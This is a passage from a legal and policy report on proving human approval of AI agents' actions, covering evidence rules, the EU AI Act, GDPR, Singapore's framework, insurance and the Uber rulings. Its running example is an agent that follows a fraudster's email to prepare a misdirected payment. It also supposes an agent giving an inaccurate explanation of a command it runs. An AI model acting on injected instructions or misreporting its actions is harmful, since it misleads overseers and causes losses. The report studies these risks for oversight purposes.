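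Log entries that the agent itself writes are harder to classify. Suppose one says, "User confirmed the supplier's new bank details." It reads like a witness's account. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and an AI process can't be cross-examined. In the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from repeating what an AI "told" them. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones.

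Bellin's proposal would help a clerk who never confirmed anything, because a jury could not hear what the agent wrote until the company had justified it. Under the current rules, the clerk can still challenge that evidence as unreliable or unfairly prejudicial, but no rule addresses it directly.

### Would Rule 707 reach an approval log?

In 2025, the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence, the machine's output would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. According to the law firm Proskauer, one of the committee's examples was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

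Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and many people objected that "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. It redrafted the rule to cover only products of artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances, and planned to discuss the redraft with technologists and lawyers in the autumn. The committee would have to publish the new version for another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project.

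Neither version of the rule would apply to the log line in the payment case, because a colleague who had watched the clerk click "approve" at 4:12 could testify to it without being an expert. The harness also probably isn't AI under the redraft, because it only stores the click and the redraft covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Other parts of the same log might be covered. The agent may have rated the invoice as 97 percent likely to be genuine, or the company may later use an AI tool that infers from mouse movements that the clerk never scrolled down to the account number. Conclusions like these would normally need an expert. Under Furman's draft note, a judge would usually look at whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output.

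The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), which might matter more to the clerk, who may have only a screenshot to show that the account number wasn't on the page. To force an inquiry under the draft, the company would need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone had fabricated the screenshot with generative AI. The clerk would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic, and the clerk's own testimony would not ordinarily be enough.

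*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists signs suggested by the committee's reporter that could support a challenge, including odd timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the item. A company with full access to its own servers can explain such gaps more easily than a clerk with a picture on a phone. Deepfake challenges are still rare in federal courts. In a survey with 931 responses, only fifteen judges reported one to a photograph, video or audio recording. The committee hadn't approved the draft when it met in October 2026.

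### The English presumption that computers work

Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts admit hearsay, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. A company can prove its business records with a certificate signed by one of its officers. Most arguments over an approval log are therefore about whether to believe it.

English courts presume that a computer, like a mechanical instrument, was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. This helps a party relying on an approval log. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the party offering a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the Law Commission's recommendation, and the presumption then applied in criminal cases too.

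The presumption determines who has to produce evidence first. If the company offers its log against the vendor, the vendor has to point to a reason to doubt that the software worked, such as a known fault, a duplicated entry, or bank data that conflict with the log. If it does, the company has to prove that the record is reliable.

This arrangement is sensible when both sides can examine the system. It is much less fair to a clerk accused of approving the wrong account, because the employer or the vendor holds the error reports that could raise the doubt. The Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software, made this weakness widely known.

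Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It limited the call to criminal proceedings and suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages and digital photographs, from any new test. Such a reform would leave the presumption in place for a civil claim over the 48,000 euros.

Presuming that the computer worked also doesn't establish that its proposal was sound or that the clerk could see the problem. An agent that reads a fraudster's email and prepares the payment the fraudster requested may be working exactly as designed. The presumption is better suited to an automatic timestamp than to a language model's statement of what a user wanted.

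### Rules that say what an approval must contain

Most signature law lets the people who design the form decide what an approval contains, but American drug regulation is stricter. Since August 1997, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has applied to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies and others to keep. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it onto another record by ordinary means.

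The regulation also helps tie a signature to a person. Each signature must belong to one person, and the organisation must verify that person's identity before assigning it. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. The system must be set up so that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together. Written policies must hold individuals accountable for what they do under their signatures.

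Part 11 doesn't apply to an ordinary company's invoices, but it shows how little the payment log records. Under the same standard, the entry would have to state whether the clerk had reviewed the payment, authorised it, or both, though the word "reviewed" wouldn't prove that a review took place. The regulation even makes rapid approval easier, since a person who signs several records in one continuous session needs both components for the first signature but only one for each signature after that.

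EU payment law goes further in tying an approval to the details of an action. Under the second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must generally use strong authentication for a remote electronic payment and link it to a specific amount and payee. Regulation 2018/389 sets out how this "dynamic linking" works:

1. The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The system generates an authentication code specific to both.
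3. The bank accepts only a code that matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

For a batch of payments, the code must match the total amount and the specified payees. The rules remain in force, although EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a new payments regulation that would replace much of the directive.

Dynamic linking protects the payer's approval from later changes. If the clerk approves the 48,000 euros in the bank's own app and the agent then substitutes another payee, the code fails and the payment shouldn't go through. But if the fraudulent payee was already there when the clerk approved, the code remains valid and links the clerk to the wrong payment.

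Also, the link is part of the authentication with the bank, which may be a separate step from the click on the vendor's screen. Article 17 of the regulation lets banks skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems that the authorities accept as equally secure. A company that connects its agent to the bank through such a system may have no code linking the clerk to the payee.

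Under the directive, a bank that pays the account number in the order has generally executed the order correctly, even if the account belongs to someone other than the named payee. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises a euro transfer, and to warn the payer if they don't match. A business that submits payments in bundles can opt out. If the check takes place, the bank's record of the warning is strong independent evidence, since it could show that the bank warned the company about the mismatch before the money left. The company would still have to prove that the warning reached the clerk and not just the agent.

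Article 72 of the directive limits what a bank can prove from its own log. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that someone used the payment instrument is not necessarily enough on its own to prove that the customer authorised the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The bank must supply supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

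This is the clearest legal recognition that a log entry is not the same as an authorisation. But it applies between a bank and its customer, not between the company and its clerk. A bank can also ask business customers to give up the protection of Article 72 by contract, so the company in the payment case would have to check its banking terms before relying on it.

### Signing without reading

Signature law doesn't have to settle whether signers examined what they signed, because contract law often binds them either way. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held that a café owner was bound by the small print in an order form for a cigarette machine, although she had signed without reading it. Businesses could hardly rely on signatures if signers could get out of a deal by proving they hadn't paid attention.

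The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treat clicks in much the same way. They say that a website visitor who clicks "I agree" after having had the ability to see the conditions should be bound, and they don't address whether the visitor looked. The Act gives some protection to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen showing everything the person had entered would remove that protection.

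A court deciding whether the clerk was negligent has to consider what the clerk did before clicking. It should not apply the contract rule and treat the signature as proof of a careful check, because a signature can bind the company to a supplier and still be very weak evidence that anybody read the account number.

Other evidence has to fill the gap. The clerk can testify and face cross-examination. The harness may have recorded when the page opened and whether the clerk viewed the supplier's details. In federal court, Rule 406 also allows evidence of a person's habit or an organisation's routine practice to prove what happened on a particular occasion. If the clerk approved every invoice for six months within two seconds of it appearing, the vendor could offer that pattern as evidence that the clerk didn't read this one. If the company's clerks routinely telephone suppliers before accepting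 new bank details, the company could respond with evidence of that practice.

### When the record is missing

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) allows a party to use a missing entry in regularly kept records to prove that something didn't happen, unless the circumstances make the records untrustworthy. In Zhao's example, the authorization server had no grant for the email of 6 March. A court could infer that nobody had approved the email, but only because other evidence showed that the server's log was complete. If the harness had dropped a few entries that week, the missing grant would prove very little.

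Destroying a record has more serious consequences than failing to create one. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if the party fails to do so, the data are lost, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm, such as letting the parties tell the jury about the missing log. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data. The judge can then presume that the lost log was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

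Suppose the company discovers the misdirected payment on day 20, and its software automatically deletes screen records on day 30. If the company expects a dispute but carelessly lets the deletion go ahead, the judge can order measures to make up for the lost record but can't tell the jury to assume that the screen showed the wrong thing. The judge can give that instruction if a manager allowed the deletion in order to destroy the record. The bank's data may still show where the money went, but it can't replace the record of what the clerk saw.

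English courts can draw similar inferences from a party's conduct. In the classic case, *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality. In the business courts today, parties who know they may be involved in a case must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents, including suspending routine deletion.

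Neither set of rules requires a company to have recorded the clerk's screen. A company that never stored it hasn't destroyed anything, and may look safer than one that stored it and lost it. But the burden of proof remains, so a company with a weak record may lose its case even without a sanction.

The vendor often holds the most useful data, such as the version of the screen in use that day and the instructions the agent received. Parties to American lawsuits must produce documents within their control, which can include data they have a contractual right to obtain, and they can subpoena records from others. A subpoena can't recover what the vendor has deleted under its ordinary retention schedule. The company therefore needs a contract that gives it access to those records and requires the vendor to keep them longer than it usually takes to discover a wrong payment.

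## What regulators and insurers ask a deployer to show

Regulators and insurers can tell a company which records they want before anything goes wrong, whereas a court has to decide with whatever records survive. Regulators and insurers mostly ask about the company, not the approver. A regulator wants to know whether the company set up proper supervision, and an insurer wants to know how likely it is to have to pay.

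Several of these rules don't cover the misdirected payment, because they protect people subject to automated decisions more than companies that lose money. Suppose the same company also uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent scores each candidate and drafts the rejections, and a recruiter has to click "approve" before a rejection goes out.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and recruitment is one of the listed uses. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the position that having a recruiter approve each rejection doesn't take the agent out of that class, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A company that builds its own agent for sifting CVs may also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's name for an organisation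 that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, which matter most for approval records.

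A transitional rule could exempt some agents from these duties for longer. If the company starts using its recruitment agent before December 2027, the duties will apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). These include events that help identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and let the deployer monitor its operation. This general duty doesn't mention the person who approves an output. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim, such as "a person approves every rejection".

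The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database was searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. A log that names the verifiers is close to a proper approval record, but the Act doesn't require one for the recruiter's click.

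For all high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

These abilities closely resemble the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. But Article 14 mainly governs how the provider builds and supplies the system. A vendor could comply by giving the recruiter a clear display and a working override, even if there were no record of whether the recruiter used either on a given morning.

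*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could matter a lot for a recruiter with four hundred candidates to clear in a day. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they escalate to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is a commentator's reading, and the Commission has yet to give its own. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the deployer's duties to later guidelines.

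Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have a matching duty under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

In England a claimant usually has six years to sue in contract or negligence, so a company that deletes its logs at the six-month minimum could face a claim more than five years after the evidence has gone. But data protection law restricts how long the company can keep personal data. A log of how quickly a named recruiter clicks is personal data about the recruiter, and the company needs a good reason to keep it for years.

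The payment agent is probably not high-risk, so the Act applies to it mainly through the general duty on AI literacy, which covers every provider and deployer. The July 2026 regulation weakened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure, to the best of their ability, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development. An attendance list from a short course might satisfy a regulator, but it would be poor evidence that the clerk knew the agent accepted new bank details from emails.

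### What the draft logging standards cover

Article 12 is general because the EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two drafts divide the work on logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical specification for logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 fits logging to the Act's requirements. By June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date.

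The headings in the European draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), closely follow Article 12. Some cover events that help to analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help deployers monitor a system. The only heading about human reviewers, "Natural persons involved in review", comes under remote biometric identification.

Anyone who wants the standard to cover other approvers may have to wait for a second edition. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, in which case comments from the enquiry would go into the next version.

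A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the scope in the Serbian entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the vendor of the recruitment agent would be its most likely user.

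The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a draft about agents' permissions that applies more directly to the clerk's click. Zhao quotes its rule that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A confirmation must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. But the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested without details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to send a payment, with no account number. Guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for logging those details, but neither document creates a legal duty.

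### Human review as a way out of the rules

Under European data protection law and California's privacy rules, human review can put a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. A company therefore has a strong reason to claim that its recruiter's review was real, and a rejected candidate has a reason to dispute it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

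Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely", which the article doesn't define. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the recruiter routinely applies the agent's scores without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A Dutch appeal court later ruled on whether Uber's human reviews met this test.

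The guidelines also tell companies assessing the risks of the processing to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That record describes the process and doesn't cover each approval. But the regulation makes companies responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a company that relies on the recruiter's review needs evidence that the reviews took place. A column of "approved" entries would be weak evidence if the recruiter never changed a result.

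The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in its AI guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

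California's rules define the test in more detail. They come from the state's privacy agency, and businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person to:

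1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter has to meet all three conditions. A senior recruiter with full authority would still fail by looking only at the agent's score if the candidate's CV was also relevant. If the recruiter fails, the company must notify candidates before using the technology, give them information about how it used it, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide. The agency narrowed the final wording, which made the definition of human involvement much more important.

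The privacy rules don't list the documents that would prove human involvement. Training records could support the first condition, and past decisions that the recruiter overturned could support the third. The second is the hardest to prove because it depends on what the recruiter did with a particular application. California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep input and output data from automated hiring systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. However, keeping the agent's score doesn't show that the recruiter considered anything else.

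### Singapore's advice on approving an agent's actions

Of these regimes, only Singapore's was written for agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than sixty companies. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as guidance, so companies can choose whether to follow it.

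IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. If the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor is reachable, the agent should not be able to act.

Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and clear and should show the risk, because people struggle with long logs and raw data. This would help the clerk, but it creates a problem for the record, since the clerk approves a summary while the agent carries out something more detailed. In one of the framework's case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, displays a plain-language explanation of a command before backing up a database. The explanation states that the backup won't modify the original data. If an explanation like this were wrong, the engineer would have approved something different from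 what the agent did, and an investigator would need both the explanation and the command to find that out.

In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The software can require a new approval if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious. For a routine command, however, the only human approval may be weeks old, and the person who gave it never saw the action in dispute.

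IMDA suggests companies could require a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. A sentence explaining why the new bank details looked genuine would be much better evidence than a click, but it would lose most of its value if clerks pasted the same sentence into every request.

IMDA also wants companies to audit their approvers. A low override rate, meaning that people rarely reject or change what the agent proposes, may be a sign of rubber-stamping, though it can also mean that the agent was accurate. Short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. A company that collects these figures can't easily claim later that it didn't know how quickly its clerks were approving payments.

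The framework advises, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that the company should record each delegation clearly. In the payment case, if the clerk's limit was 10,000 euros, the agent should not have been able to pay 48,000 on the clerk's approval. IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user.

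Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, describes how it limits a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Specialised hardware blocks anything outside those limits and logs the attempt. The director's approval is therefore easy to prove and precise about the total, but a limit on the total doesn't by itself stop a smaller payment from going to the wrong person.

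IMDA holds that both the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable. It doesn't explain how to divide that accountability, so its framework would support a claim that the clerk was responsible for overseeing the agent, but wouldn't settle how much of the loss the clerk should answer for.

### What none of the regimes requires

The table covers what each regime requires or recommends for the approval itself. The entries for the AI Act apply to high-risk systems.

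| Item | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | California privacy rules | Singapore framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Logs must name reviewers only for remote biometric identification | No rule on recording a name | No rule on recording a name | Link each agent to a supervising agent, person or department |
| Time | Start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification | The stage at which a human takes part | No rule | Track how long reviewers take |
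| Material seen | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Output and other relevant information | Short request that shows the risk |
| Reasons | No written reason for each approval | No written reason for each approval | No written reason for each approval | Possible written justification for high-risk actions |
| Authority | Overseer needs authority and a way to override | Reviewer must be able to change the decision | Reviewer must be able to make or change the decision | Agent should not exceed the user's own permissions |
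| Training | Competence and training | Competence | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Training on common failures, plus expertise in the subject |
| Retention | At least six months for logs | No longer than necessary | No period for individual reviews | No set period, but records of failures should be undeletable |

The regimes agree most about the reviewer's authority and competence. They require much less to link an approval to a particular action. None of them requires the company to keep a copy of what the approver saw, or to tie the approval to the exact payee, account number and amount. The EU's payment rules do tie a payer's approval to an amount and a payee, but only as part of authentication with the bank.

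A company could therefore follow all four and still be unable to tell whether its clerk saw the wrong account number. It would have good evidence that the clerk had the training and power to reject the payment, which could make the clerk look more blameworthy than the facts justify.

### Insurance exclusions that ignore the approval

American companies usually use general liability policies to insure against other people's claims for injury, property damage, defamation and similar wrongs. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms written by Verisk, an insurance data company. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising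 injury, and form CG 35 08 is for separate policies on products and completed work.

The exclusions make no exception for outputs a person approved. Suppose an agent drafts a defamatory email and an employee approves it. In a negligence claim, the approval might count as evidence of supervision. Under the exclusion, the insurer would ask only whether the injury arose out of generative AI, and American courts usually read "arising out of" broadly. The company could argue that the harm came from the employee's decision to send the email, but it is unsettled how courts will treat that argument.

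W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a much wider "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for claims based on any use of AI, including claims over inadequate AI procedures and training. If a claimant proved that an insured company had trained its approvers badly, that proof could also leave the company without cover for the claim.

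Because the Verisk exclusions are optional, their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. Insurers file policy wording with state regulators, but there is no public count of companies that have accepted an AI exclusion or of claims refused under one.

### Crime policies and the clerk's consent

A general liability policy wouldn't normally cover the missing 48,000 euros. The company would claim under its crime or cyber policy, and which part of the cover applies could depend on the clerk's approval.

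Cover for funds transfer fraud typically applies when a criminal sends the bank an instruction without the company's knowledge or consent. In *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance* (2017), an accounting firm wired a client's money after receiving fraudulent emails. A federal appeals court held that this cover didn't apply, because the firm knew about the transfers and had requested them. An insurer could make the same argument about a payment the clerk approved.

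Cover for computer fraud has sometimes been more generous. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to a fraudster who had posed as a supplier and emailed new bank details. Another federal appeals court held that the policy covered the loss, although the company's own staff had authorised the payments. Results depend heavily on each policy's wording.

Many insurers now sell separate cover, often with a lower limit, for payments that someone tricks an employee into making. They commonly ask applicants whether staff confirm changes of bank details by calling a number already on file, and some make that call a condition of cover. In the payment case, the company would need a record of the call, and the clerk's click on the agent's screen wouldn't replace it.

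A company can lose its insurance cover if it gives a wrong answer on its application. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also sue to cancel a deployer's policy if the deployer wrongly stated that a person reviews every payment its agent proposes.

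English law is more graduated. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can refuse all claims if the company misdescribed its controls deliberately or recklessly. If the mistake was innocent or careless and the insurer would only have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion to the shortfall in premium. If it charged 5,000 pounds but would have charged 10,000 had it known that clerks approved payments in two seconds, it could pay half the claim, or 24,000 euros before any excess.

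The Act can also protect a company that broke a policy condition. Suppose the policy requires two approvers and only one approved. The insurer can't rely on that breach if the company shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, unless the policy validly excludes this protection. If the company can prove from the log that the agent changed the account after the final approval, it has a good argument that a second approver would have made no difference.

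### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now cover AI failures expressly. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI that performs below an agreed level. Armilla, a specialist insurer, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's in 2025 for losses from AI that underperforms. For such cover, records of the system's accuracy may matter more than records of who approved its outputs. Coalition, a cyber insurer, extended its funds transfer fraud cover in 2024 to fraudulent instructions that use deepfakes or other AI. That would help if a criminal imitated a supplier's voice, but less clearly if the company's own agent misread an invoice.

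The clearest published requirements come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines audits of AI agents with insurance. Its certification standard, AIUC-1, first published in 2025, requires companies to log their AI systems' actions and outputs, flag high-risk outputs for human review, and prevent tool calls outside a system's intended scope. Independent auditors assess these controls. Certification can show an insurer that a payment agent's approval step worked when the auditors tested it, but settling a dispute about one payment would still require the log for that payment.

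How insurers use approval records to set premiums or pay claims is not publicly documented, because underwriting guidelines and claims files are usually confidential and many disputes settle privately. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with detailed approval records pays a lower premium than one that logs a single line per click, or whether insurers check how long the reviewer took to respond before paying a claim. A company whose policy requires human review should therefore get the insurer to agree in writing what counts as a review and which records will prove it.

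## Cases that turned on a human's sign-off

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much weight to give a human sign-off, though mostly in disputes over simpler software than today's agents. Uber's drivers and Cigna's patients complained that a company had exaggerated the human role in a decision or left it out. British subpostmasters, American lawyers and the operator of a self-driving test car instead had to answer personally for something a machine had produced, because of their signature or their job.

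### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Between 2018 and 2020 Uber permanently shut four drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. It told them the decision was final and gave three of them no details of what they had supposedly done. The drivers asked the Dutch courts to make Uber explain how its systems had reached the decision.

Uber responded that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and their protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Krakow and that Uber claimed it investigated each case manually.

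Uber won on this point at first, and said in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* that the lower court had confirmed its processes "have meaningful human involvement". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that part of the decision on 4 April 2023, as Fountain Court Chambers reports. It found that the human step was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the translation in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the drivers' side.

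The court looked for several kinds of evidence that Uber had not supplied:

- an explanation of how the staff had influenced the decisions;
- the qualifications and knowledge of the staff;
- examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent;
- any sign that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side.

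A log with two reviewers' names beside each deactivation would not have filled any of these gaps. The protocols didn't fill them either, because they show only what Uber told its reviewers to do. A list of drivers whom the software had flagged but the reviewers had cleared would probably have been much more persuasive.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said that someone had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it, so the court thought it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview is easier to prove than a silent review because the driver was there too, but it is still incomplete evidence, since an interviewer may have no power to change the result.

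The finding entitled the other three drivers to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to information about automated decision-making to fully automated decisions, so Uber owed an explanation only where its human review had been nominal. Metikoš objects that a person may need an explanation just as much when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it.

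An Uber spokesperson quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* said the court had failed to recognise "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and the company did not rule out an appeal. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the required information. By then it owed them 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had only supplied more details of the human review that the appeal court had already discounted.

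The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff in Krakow did enough. It did not find that they had done nothing, so better evidence could have led to a different result, which matters to anyone designing an approval record. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision. The drivers did not have to prove who made it, because the court looked to Uber for the evidence.

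The case concerned the drivers' right to information, not whether they had committed fraud. The court also didn't decide whether the reviewers were personally at fault, since the drivers had a claim against Uber and no reason to pursue its staff.

### Deactivations with no reviewer

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026 after finding that the company's software had suspended or removed drivers with no human taking part, so the case did not turn on a human's sign-off. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case with the Dutch authority, gives the amount as 824,990,000 euros and describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

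From 2018 to 2022, the software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour. It also blocked accounts temporarily, and in some cases permanently, when customer ratings were too low. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France.

Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because, it said, few drivers were affected. By its count, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

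If Uber had even a one-line entry for each of those 126 drivers, with a reviewer's name and a time before the permanent deactivation, it could answer the charge that nobody was involved. The same entries would not have satisfied the Amsterdam court, which had already heard that two people took each decision and wanted to know what they had contributed. A basic log can therefore disprove a claim that there was no review, but it is much less useful against a claim that the review was nominal.

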